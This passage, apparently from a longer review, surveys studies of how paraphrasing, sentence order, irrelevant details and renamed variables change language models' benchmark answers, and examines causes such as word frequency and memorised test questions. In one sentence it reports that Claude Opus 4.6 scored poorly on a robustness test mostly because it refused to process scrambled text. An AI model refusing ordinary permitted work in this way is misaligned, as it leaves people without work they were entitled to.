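| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% → 37.4% | 14% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% → 73.7% | 9% | 8% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% → 89.7% | 3% | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% → 90.5% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SimpleQA | 0.0% → 0.0% | 9% | 0% | 8% |
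| Qwen3-0.6B, TruthfulQA | 20.4% → 21.3% | 22% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% → 58.3% | 18% | 18% | 48% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% → 55.4% | 23% | 23% | 27% |

The column for right answers gained or lost combines the flip rates that Faghih and colleagues give for each direction. It is needed because many label changes on the factual benchmarks do not involve a right answer. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA with both its original answers and its majority answers, even though 23% of its labels changed. Out of 385 questions, it lost about 22 right answers and gained about 22 others. The remaining 45 or so changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, a difference that might still matter to a user.

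When questions were paraphrased, GPT-4.1 switched between right and wrong answers about twice as often on factual questions as on maths problems. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, switched more often on maths, because a model can only switch on questions that it sometimes gets right. It answered almost none of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but it solved many of the maths problems some of the time.

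GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on SimpleQA was 25.0%, and its any-wording accuracy was 49.2%. It therefore gave the right answer to about half the questions in at least one wording, but only about half of those answers survived every rewording. On TruthfulQA the two figures were 58.5% and 85.7%. (For GSM8K the paper gives two incompatible figures for GPT-4.1's strict accuracy, 70.0% and 87.2%.)

### Bad paraphrases and chance

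Some of the apparent flips come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks least often on GSM8K, at 92.4%. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It hardly changed for weak models, going from 13.7% to 13.1% for LLaMA-3 8B and from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

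This would be expected if faulty paraphrases cause errors in strong and weak models alike. Strong models make few other errors, so faulty paraphrases account for a larger share of their total. On grade-school maths, faulty paraphrases caused perhaps a third to a half of the flips in these two GPT models. The counts are small, though, with GPT-4.1 flipping on about 30 questions before the extra check and 19 after it.

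Chance also explains some of the changes in answers. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models up to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks, in seven wordings, and sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to a question differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording, so chance could account for a little over a third of the disagreement between wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

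Repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases even with greedy decoding, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

Asking a question in five different wordings, rather than five times in the same wording, raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A developer who tests a product by repeating a single wording will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable the model is for customers who each phrase the question differently.

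### Larger models and longer reasoning

The Qwen3 models are useful for studying the effect of size because they belong to one family. Each can answer directly or, in thinking mode, after a long chain of thought. The table gives mismatch rates from Faghih and colleagues, first without thinking mode and then with it. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| Size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
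|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 9.1% → 28.4% |
| 1.7 | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 21.8% → 13.7% |
| 4 | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 20.3% → 18.8% |
| 8 | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 16.3% → 20.2% |
| 14 | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| 32 | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 15.0% → 20.5% |

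On maths and TruthfulQA, larger models generally changed their answers less often, although with thinking off, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters brought no improvement. Thinking lowered the mismatch rate at every size on these three benchmarks. Much of this improvement came with higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right can rarely change its answer. For instance, thinking raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.7% to 98.4%, and its mismatch rate with thinking on was 1.6%, or two problems.

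On SimpleQA, thinking raised the mismatch rate for four of the six model sizes. The models mostly switched between a wrong answer and no attempt. The 32-billion-parameter model had a mismatch rate of 20.5%, of which only about 2 percentage points involved a right answer. The smallest model declined 90% of the original questions without thinking and 38% with it, but got under 1% right either way. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, though it can help with a calculation. The comparison is slightly uneven because the thinking runs covered fewer questions. For the largest model on TruthfulQA, they covered 275 instead of 388.

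In their later study, Faghih and colleagues found that thinking lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, by 3.0 points on average and their strict accuracy by 10.9 points. With thinking, the models got 25% of the questions right in more wordings than without it, and 32% in fewer. Scoring may explain some of these losses, because a program had to extract the chosen option from each reply, and a long chain of thought gives a model more chances to run out of space or stray from the expected format.

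Two models with the same average accuracy can also differ in how consistently they answer the same question across wordings. Suppose model A gets half the questions right whatever the wording and fails the other half, while model B gets every question right in half of its wordings. Both average 50%. If a user asks each question in five random wordings, A gets all five right for 50% of the questions and B for about 3%. B gets at least one right for about 97% of the questions, compared with 50% for A.

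Real models differ less than this. On BFCL, a benchmark of software tool calling, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3-1.7B had nearly equal average scores. GPT-5.4-Mini led by 9.6 points when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, but trailed by 6.8 points when one success was enough.

Faghih and colleagues found that these two criteria ranked models in opposite orders for 53% of the 118 pairs whose averages were within two points. That sounds dramatic, but some of it is arithmetic. If *p* is the share of wordings a model gets right for some question, then with two attempts

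*p*² + [1 − (1 − *p*)²] = 2*p*

so the chance of two successes and the chance of at least one always add up to twice the average. When two models have exactly the same average, one can lead on the first criterion only by trailing on the second. The more telling count is that 8 of the 118 pairs differed by more than two points in both directions with statistical significance.

### Stories, equations and code

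The same maths problem can also take quite different forms. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, took 85 school algebra problems and wrote each as a story, an equation and an equation in words. One story asks how far George went if he left town by bus at 20 miles per hour, walked back at 3, and was away for six hours. The equation is *x*(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. The version in words asks for the number that gives 6 when multiplied by the sum of 1/20 and 1/3.

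They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B at temperature zero. In one condition, the models had to reply with only the final answer. In the other, they had to write a short Python program, which was then run. Accuracy differed between the three forms in both conditions, but the gaps were modest when averaged over the models. Writing code didn't consistently narrow them, and for Llama the gap widened.

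Using code had a statistically significant effect on accuracy for stories and equations but not for equations written in words. All three effects were small, at most 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using code also introduced new ways to fail. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures with code came from breaking the reply format rules, not from faulty programs or wrong maths.

This experiment provides limited evidence about paraphrasing. The story requires the solver to set up the equation, while the other two versions already give it, so a difference in accuracy may reflect the extra step. Nath and colleagues also describe a fourth version as a paraphrase, but it is a different question because it changes George's speeds to 10 and 2 miles per hour and his trip to five hours, which changes the distance from 360/23 miles to 25/3. The rule against showing any working also makes the direct condition unusually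 hard, because the solver must reach 360/23 without writing anything down.

### Rewordings chosen because they fail

Unlike the studies so far, *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the tested model's responses to choose rewordings. In its system, called MASTER, one language model rewords a problem that the tested model has solved, the tested model answers the new version, and a verifier model checks whether the meaning is preserved and whether the answer is now wrong. The rewording model receives the verdict and tries again. MASTER runs five such attempts in parallel, with up to three rounds each, and stops at the first rewording that the verifier accepts and the tested model gets wrong.

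With these 15 tries, MASTER found a failure for 47% to 94% of the GSM8K problems that five small models had originally solved. The range was 22% to 35% for three models with 27 to 72 billion weights. On the 2025 AIME, a school math competition with much harder problems, the rate was 23% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking and 60% for Qwen3-32B. The competition has only 30 problems, so the counts are small, about 6 failures out of 26 solved problems for the first model and 9 out of 15 for the second.

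LLaMA-3 8B was tested on GSM8K with both ordinary paraphrases and MASTER. With ordinary paraphrases, its majority answer was wrong for 10.9% of the problems it had solved in the original wording. MASTER made it fail on 64% with 15 tries per problem, and on 88% when Hou and colleagues allowed 50. The 10.9% is a rough guide to the effect of ordinary rewording. MASTER's rates measure how often a search can find at least one wording that makes the model fail, so they rise with the number of tries. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, 15 tries would succeed for 54% of problems (1 − 0.95¹⁵) and 50 tries for 92%.

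Searching also magnifies the effect of the verifier's mistakes, because MASTER stops as soon as it finds an apparent failure. If 2% of tries changed the question's meaning and the verifier missed it, 15 tries would produce a false failure for 26% of problems, which is within the range of failure rates for the larger models. The true error rate may be lower, since Hou and colleagues chose their verifier partly because it agreed well with human judges. Some of the rewordings also add irrelevant details, which makes them more than paraphrases.

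At least some of the failures are probably genuine. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on 3,678 of MASTER's rewordings with correct solutions, its failure rate fell from 64.0% to 50.7%, which would be unlikely if bad rewordings caused all the failures. The failures are partly specific to each model. Only 18% of the rewordings that caused a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model to fail also caused an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model to fail.

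### Where the effect is still large

The best evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 comes from Humanity's First Exam, on which Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%) on a stricter score that combines repeated tries with question variants. Chance errors alone could explain most of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and more repeats would lower that figure further.

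The questions are also a poor sample of everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Failures of visual perception, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Most of these failures have little to do with rewording. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the test over the preceding six months.

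Tests that isolate wording do not yet cover the models released since July 2026. The broadest is the later study by Faghih and colleagues, which covers 18 to 21 models per benchmark, many of them small. The figures here include no models in thinking mode. For the median model, the outcome depended on the wording for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, 37% in MMLU, 20% to 24% in GSM8K, MATH-500 and BFCL, and only 6% in SimpleQA, where most models got most questions wrong under every wording. A question counts toward these shares if even one of its seven to ten wordings led to a different outcome from the rest, so the shares are much higher than the chance that any one rewording changes the answer.

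The effect is therefore largest for small models on problems they can only sometimes solve, and for questions where a familiar answer is false. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not a tiny model, also failed at least one rewording of about 40% of the theorems it knew. On school maths, ordinary paraphrases now have little effect on strong models, especially those that reason at length. Paraphrasing still affects answers to factual questions. GPT-4.1 gained or lost a right answer on 8% to 9% of them, and longer reasoning did not make the Qwen3 models more consistent on obscure facts. Newer models recall more facts and may change their answers less often on these particular benchmarks, but they will still recall some facts unreliably.

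## Do the order of facts, irrelevant details and renamed variables also change the answer?

A tester can shuffle a question's sentences, add an irrelevant fact or rename a variable while leaving nearly every word in place. Shuffling sentences or adding facts lowered the accuracy of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 by 9 to 32 points. The best models of early 2026 lose much less on the closest comparable tests, though many open models still lose a lot. Renaming variables lowers most models' accuracy on hard maths problems by a few points, and there is no sign yet that this loss is going away.

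### Facts in the order of the solution

A solver can work through the original version of Priya's problem from top to bottom because it gives the train price first, then the bus price (12 − 5), then the purchase. The reordered version opens with the purchase, then gives the bus price relative to a train price that appears only in the next sentence. The solver has to keep unfinished steps in mind or go back and reread.

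Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured this effect with logic puzzles about nonsense words. Each puzzle listed some facts about Alice and some rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a proof of a conclusion that always followed. A proof needed between 4 and 12 rules, and a single invented fact or rule made it wrong. To describe the order of the rules, Chen and colleagues used a standard score:

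*τ* = (pairs of rules in solution order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A score of 1 means the solution order, and −1 means its exact reverse. At 0.5, three-quarters of the pairs are in solution order. The table shows the share of correct proofs when the proof needed 12 rules.

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution order (*τ* = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
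| *τ* = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| *τ* = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| *τ* = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Exact reverse (*τ* = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule did not apply yet, they often made up the missing fact. GPT-4-turbo invented facts in 1.5% of the puzzles when the rules were in solution order and in 10% to 12.5% when they were not. The distance between the relevant rules and the question mattered little. With ten useless rules added, PaLM 2-L solved 35% to 37% of the puzzles whether the relevant rules came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. It solved only 16% to 20% when those rules were out of order.

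Chen and colleagues also reordered the facts in 220 grade-school maths problems. GPT-4-turbo lost 21 right answers and gained one, so its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 51.8%. These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary reshuffle, because a program tried different orders until one made a model fail, and the researchers used that order if it didn't change the right answer.

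Some of the rearranged stories are also hard to follow. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of what remains after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The problem mentions only afterwards that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The right answer is 240 bills, because the loss came before the spending, but all four models got it wrong, and one of them subtracted the 10 bills at the end to get 290. People normally tell events in the order they happened, so moving a sentence in a story removes a clue about time, unlike moving a logical rule.

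### One fact too many

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy maths problems. The sentences came from templates that varied the topic, the people mentioned and the size of the numbers. For example, the sentence added to a problem about fairground tickets might say that a neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

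OpenAI's Codex, writing out its reasoning, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the padded ones. It solved all the padded versions of only 6% of the problems, but each problem had about 40 versions, so even rare errors lower this figure sharply. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

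In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested irrelevant details that are harder to dismiss because they sound relevant. They turned 100 grade-school problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and then made a further set with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

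| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

o1-preview and o1-mini were early reasoning models, trained to work at length before answering. Accuracy fell about half as much for o1-preview as for GPT-4o, but only slightly less for o1-mini than for GPT-4o, so longer reasoning was not enough by itself to prevent the drop.

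### Would a careful reader ignore the clause?

People usually mention things because they matter, and in school maths nearly every number is there to be used, so a reader may reasonably look for a use for an added fact. In another problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The answer key leaves out the donation and gives $60. Both o1 models compared the items left after the donation and answered $39. The word "if" ties the donation to the question, and there is no other reason to mention it. Adding the donation therefore arguably doesn't preserve the problem's meaning, by the definition used for Priya's problem.

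The objection is weaker for the kiwi problem, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi, although the word "but" suggests that the five small ones are an exception. It is weaker still for a problem in which the solver must work out what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies and is told that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off today's prices, which no sensible reading of the problem supports.

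Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved examples in the prompt to show models what to do. In one experiment, the examples were versions of the same problem without the extra clause, and they didn't help Llama 3 8B. This doesn't answer the objection, because a clause that appears only in the last version looks more deliberate. In a second experiment, the examples were different problems, each with a clause that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These examples had made the author's intention clear, so a reasonable guess about that intention can't fully explain the errors, at least for these small models.

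Ideally, people would answer the same problems for comparison. Shi and colleagues cite psychologists' findings that irrelevant information makes some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. The sentences added in their own study could also be distracting because they are implausible. In one problem, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24, and according to the added sentence, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. He would have been 12 then and 14 when Claire was born, so a careful reader might stop to check for a misprint.

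### Retests on reasoning models

Nobody seems to have rerun the rearranged stories or the kiwi problems on current models, so the evidence on those models comes from newer tests with different designs. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to competition problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. One change reverses the order of the sentences, and three weave in the text of a second problem by line, word or character. The rest include writing the words backwards and laying the text out in a zigzag. For nearly all of the changes, they explained the change in the prompt and told the model to undo it before solving the problem.

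GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average over the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Most of these changes are much harsher than shuffling a few sentences, so models this strong are unlikely to lose much from ordinary reordering. The test is weaker evidence about irrelevant details, because the prompt told the model which problem to ignore, while in the kiwi problem the model has to decide for itself what to ignore.

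The open reasoning models did far worse. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost 47%. Scrambled characters account for part of this, and Qwen3 fell to zero on some of those tasks. Golikov and colleagues also counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong. (Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text.) In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the original wording and asked the models to solve several unrelated problems in one reply. All five open models became less accurate on the last problem, so a model's own earlier work can also distract it.

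Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, came closer to the original order test. Their puzzles consist of statements such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team", and the model must decide whether they can all be true together. The researchers shuffled the statements for four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B. The order still made a statistically significant difference in every family of puzzles. But in one family shuffling helped, apparently because adjacent related statements had led the models to settle too early on a wrong pattern. The effect was weakest in the family built from long chains of implications, which most resembles the puzzles of Chen and colleagues.

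In three of the four families, adding statements about unrelated people significantly lowered accuracy. Whether the puzzle was about teams, letters or locked doors hardly mattered, as long as each statement followed a fixed pattern. When a language model rewrote each statement as a short narrative paragraph, accuracy fell by about 25 points. A second automatic check recovered the right logical content from 95.4% of the paragraphs on the first attempt, so mistranslation probably explains only part of the loss. But a solver has to get dozens of statements right, so a few mistranslated ones could spoil a whole puzzle.

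Other studies of open or older models found similar effects. Yao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model did best when the facts followed the order of the solution, and did worse as the number of irrelevant facts grew. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant context and found that it affected both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed some of their judgements about whether two sentences mean the same thing when the order of the sentences was reversed.

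Experts who know a problem well can still find edits that lower a model's success rate. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists one olympiad problem on which such edits cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 70% to 20%. This is only one example, and the edits exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions, so readers may disagree about what the question means.

### New names for the variables

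Renaming avoids most of these disputes, since a formula means the same whatever letters it uses. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the names of people and things in grade-school problems affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Only the name changes test invariance, because new numbers change the problem itself. The models also mostly scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 original problems. Ivanova and colleagues later argued that many of these differences were not statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept this if the two sets of questions are treated as separate samples.

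Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested renaming on much harder material. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, contains 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and five variants of each. Four variants only rename variables and parameters. For a volume *V* that depends on *r* and *h*, the new names are:

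- *descriptive*, such as "volume", "radius" and "altitude"
- *unrelated*, such as "calendar", "monument" and "daybreak"
- *misleading*, with the volume called "surfacearea"
- *garbled*, such as "mnbvcxza"

A program rejected any new name already in use, so these variants keep the right answer by construction. The fifth variant changes the problem and its answer but keeps the general method of solution. In one case, a buoy made of two cones becomes a single cone, and the best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to 1.55. The table gives each model's accuracy on the originals and the change in points for each variant.

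| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Different problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.9 | −14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | −0.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −15.2 |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | +1.5 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
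| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.6% | −1.7 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −3.4 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3 | 28.2% | +1.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −13.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.2% | −1.4 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | −2.5 | −3.2 | −4.4 | −4.9 | −11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.8% | −0.9 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
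| Llama 4 | 15.7% | −1.2 | −2.7 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover | 15.5% | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.8% | +0.1 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| Mistral | 5.5% | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.3% | −0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.6 |

The last column shows the largest losses, but it doesn't measure invariance, and many of the new problems are harder than the originals. Another model, which was not given any test results, compared each pair and rated 487 of the new problems harder, 27 easier and 537 about equal. On the pairs rated about equal, the average loss was only 3.4 points, still more than the 0.2 to 2.0 points for the four kinds of renaming.

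The new problems also needed a more elaborate check, in which all five copies of OpenAI's o3 had to approve each problem twice in a row. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed problem would pass with a probability below one in ten billion, but they assume that the copies' errors are independent, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws. They also manually audited 10% of the accepted problems and found no substantive errors, which is better evidence.

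Renaming variables lowered average accuracy by at most 5.6 points, but misleading and garbled names lowered it for all 18 models. Individual answers changed far more often. Pooled together, the models failed 30.0% of the problems they had solved in the original form when the variables had descriptive names, and 35.7% when the names were garbled. Much of that 30% is probably chance, because descriptive names hardly changed average accuracy and each model answered each version only once. Garbled names then add perhaps six points to the failure rate.

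Hao and colleagues also reran problems that four of the models had solved but then failed after renaming. Giving the model the opening lines of an expert's solution corrected 90 answers that were wrong in a plain rerun, but made 28 wrong that had been right. Giving it the opening lines of its own earlier, correct solution made no significant difference. The expert's lines may have helped just by making a hard problem easier, regardless of the variable names.

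Renaming seems to affect stronger models too. On a sample of 100 problems, garbled names lowered the accuracy of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 58.8% to 47.1%, a larger drop than for any model in the main study. But only 85 of the problems had usable results for both versions, so the difference comes to ten problems. The other three kinds of renaming lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and none of those drops was statistically significant.

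## Why does wording change the answer?

A model's answer could depend on the wording for at least six reasons, and several may apply at once. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Frequency in training text | Common words and phrasings get better answers than rare ones |
| Memorised test questions | The published wording beats reworded versions, and the old answer persists when the numbers change |
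| Sentence patterns tied to topics | A familiar pattern brings out the usual answer even when the words no longer ask for it |
| Unreliable retrieval | A better cue, or a stronger internal signal, brings out an answer the model failed to give |
| Reading from left to right | Facts help more when they come before the sentences that depend on them |
| Early divergence | Two versions end in the same answer if the model starts its working the same way |

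### Frequency in the training text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict text should do better with probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task used a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones.

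The effect persisted in early reasoning models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o1 handled rare tasks almost as well as common ones, but its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

Answer probability can't directly explain why a model's answer changes between paraphrases, because every version of Priya's problem has the same correct answer. Only the question and the working differ in probability. Two smaller experiments by McCoy and colleagues are closer to paraphrasing. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words and 17% in alternating capitals. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.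 That improvement fits the frequency account, but GPT-4 also improved when the prompt included a sentence describing the task only as returning an answer based on an input, and frequency doesn't obviously explain why.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested frequency on actual paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini rewrote grade-school maths problems ten times in common words and ten times in rare ones. The researchers scored each version by the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

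frequency of a sentence = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

One study compared the versions of each problem whose wording scored as most and least common, using only the 738 pairs that three annotators all judged to match the original in meaning. The common version raised accuracy from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The gain of about eight points in all three models is notable, but frequency may not be the cause. The rewriting instructions specified "less common, more complex words", so the rare versions may simply be harder to read. The baselines are also oddly low, given that GPT-4o mini solved 91.7% of the grade-school problems in tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it also solved the common one, though chance alone would normally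 produce some exceptions.

### Memorised test questions

Popular benchmarks are on the internet, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. To check for this, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, gave models 100 competition problems, each in its original wording, three paraphrases, three versions with changed numbers and five translations. A model that recalls the exact text should do well only on the original. One that recalls the answer might also do well on the paraphrases and translations, but not on the versions with new numbers.

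Each model had 16 attempts at each paraphrase, and a paraphrase counted as solved if any attempt was right.

| Model | Solved in any paraphrase | Solved in all three | Solved problems that failed in some paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before further training | 53% | 26% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on worked solutions | 75% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, as released | 89% | 84% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, before further training | 55% | 33% | 40% |
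| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on worked solutions | 81% | 65% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before further training | 22% | 5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, fine-tuned on worked solutions | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, after reinforcement learning | 45% | 20% | 56% |

Chance alone can produce high values in the last column, even if a model isn't sensitive to wording. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time in every wording. In 16 attempts, it has a 56% chance of solving a given paraphrase at least once. Among such problems with at least one solved paraphrase, 81% would also have an unsolved one. As a control, Li and colleagues split 48 attempts at the *original* wording into three batches of 16. The Qwen3 models also became more consistent across these batches with training, so much of the improvement in the table probably comes from higher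 solve rates.

The results on translated problems are evidence against recall of the exact English text. On a single attempt, the released Qwen3-4B solved 69.2% of the problems in English, 70.1% in Swedish and 69.8% in Arabic. It solved only 31.4% in Swahili, but a weak command of Swahili explains that better than memorised English does. The released Qwen3 models also stayed consistent when the numbers in the problems changed, which recall of old answers can't explain.

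None of this rules out memorisation of particular problems. Li and colleagues trained models 10 or 20 times on the same 200 problems, then tried to distinguish these from 200 unseen ones by how predictable the answers were to the models. Their detectors scored at most 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since detectors can barely find memorisation that researchers deliberately caused, failing to find it in a released model is weak evidence that it is absent.

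Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found clearer signs of recall when they removed the chain of thought. They selected grade-school problems that three reasoning models could solve in ten tries without written working, then changed one number in each. On the English problems, the models still gave the old answer 27% to 32% of the time. With working allowed, this fell to 16% to 25%. About a tenth of the edits left the right answer unchanged, so these figures overstate recall.

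When Liu and colleagues paraphrased the English problems instead, the models solved 70% to 86% of them without written working and 99% to 100% with it. Some of the drop without working is a selection effect, because the researchers had chosen problems the models had just solved, and the models would also have failed some of these on a second run with the same wording. Memorisation therefore probably contributes to some of the changed answers on easy, widely copied problems, mainly when a model has to answer without working.

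### Sentence patterns tied to topics

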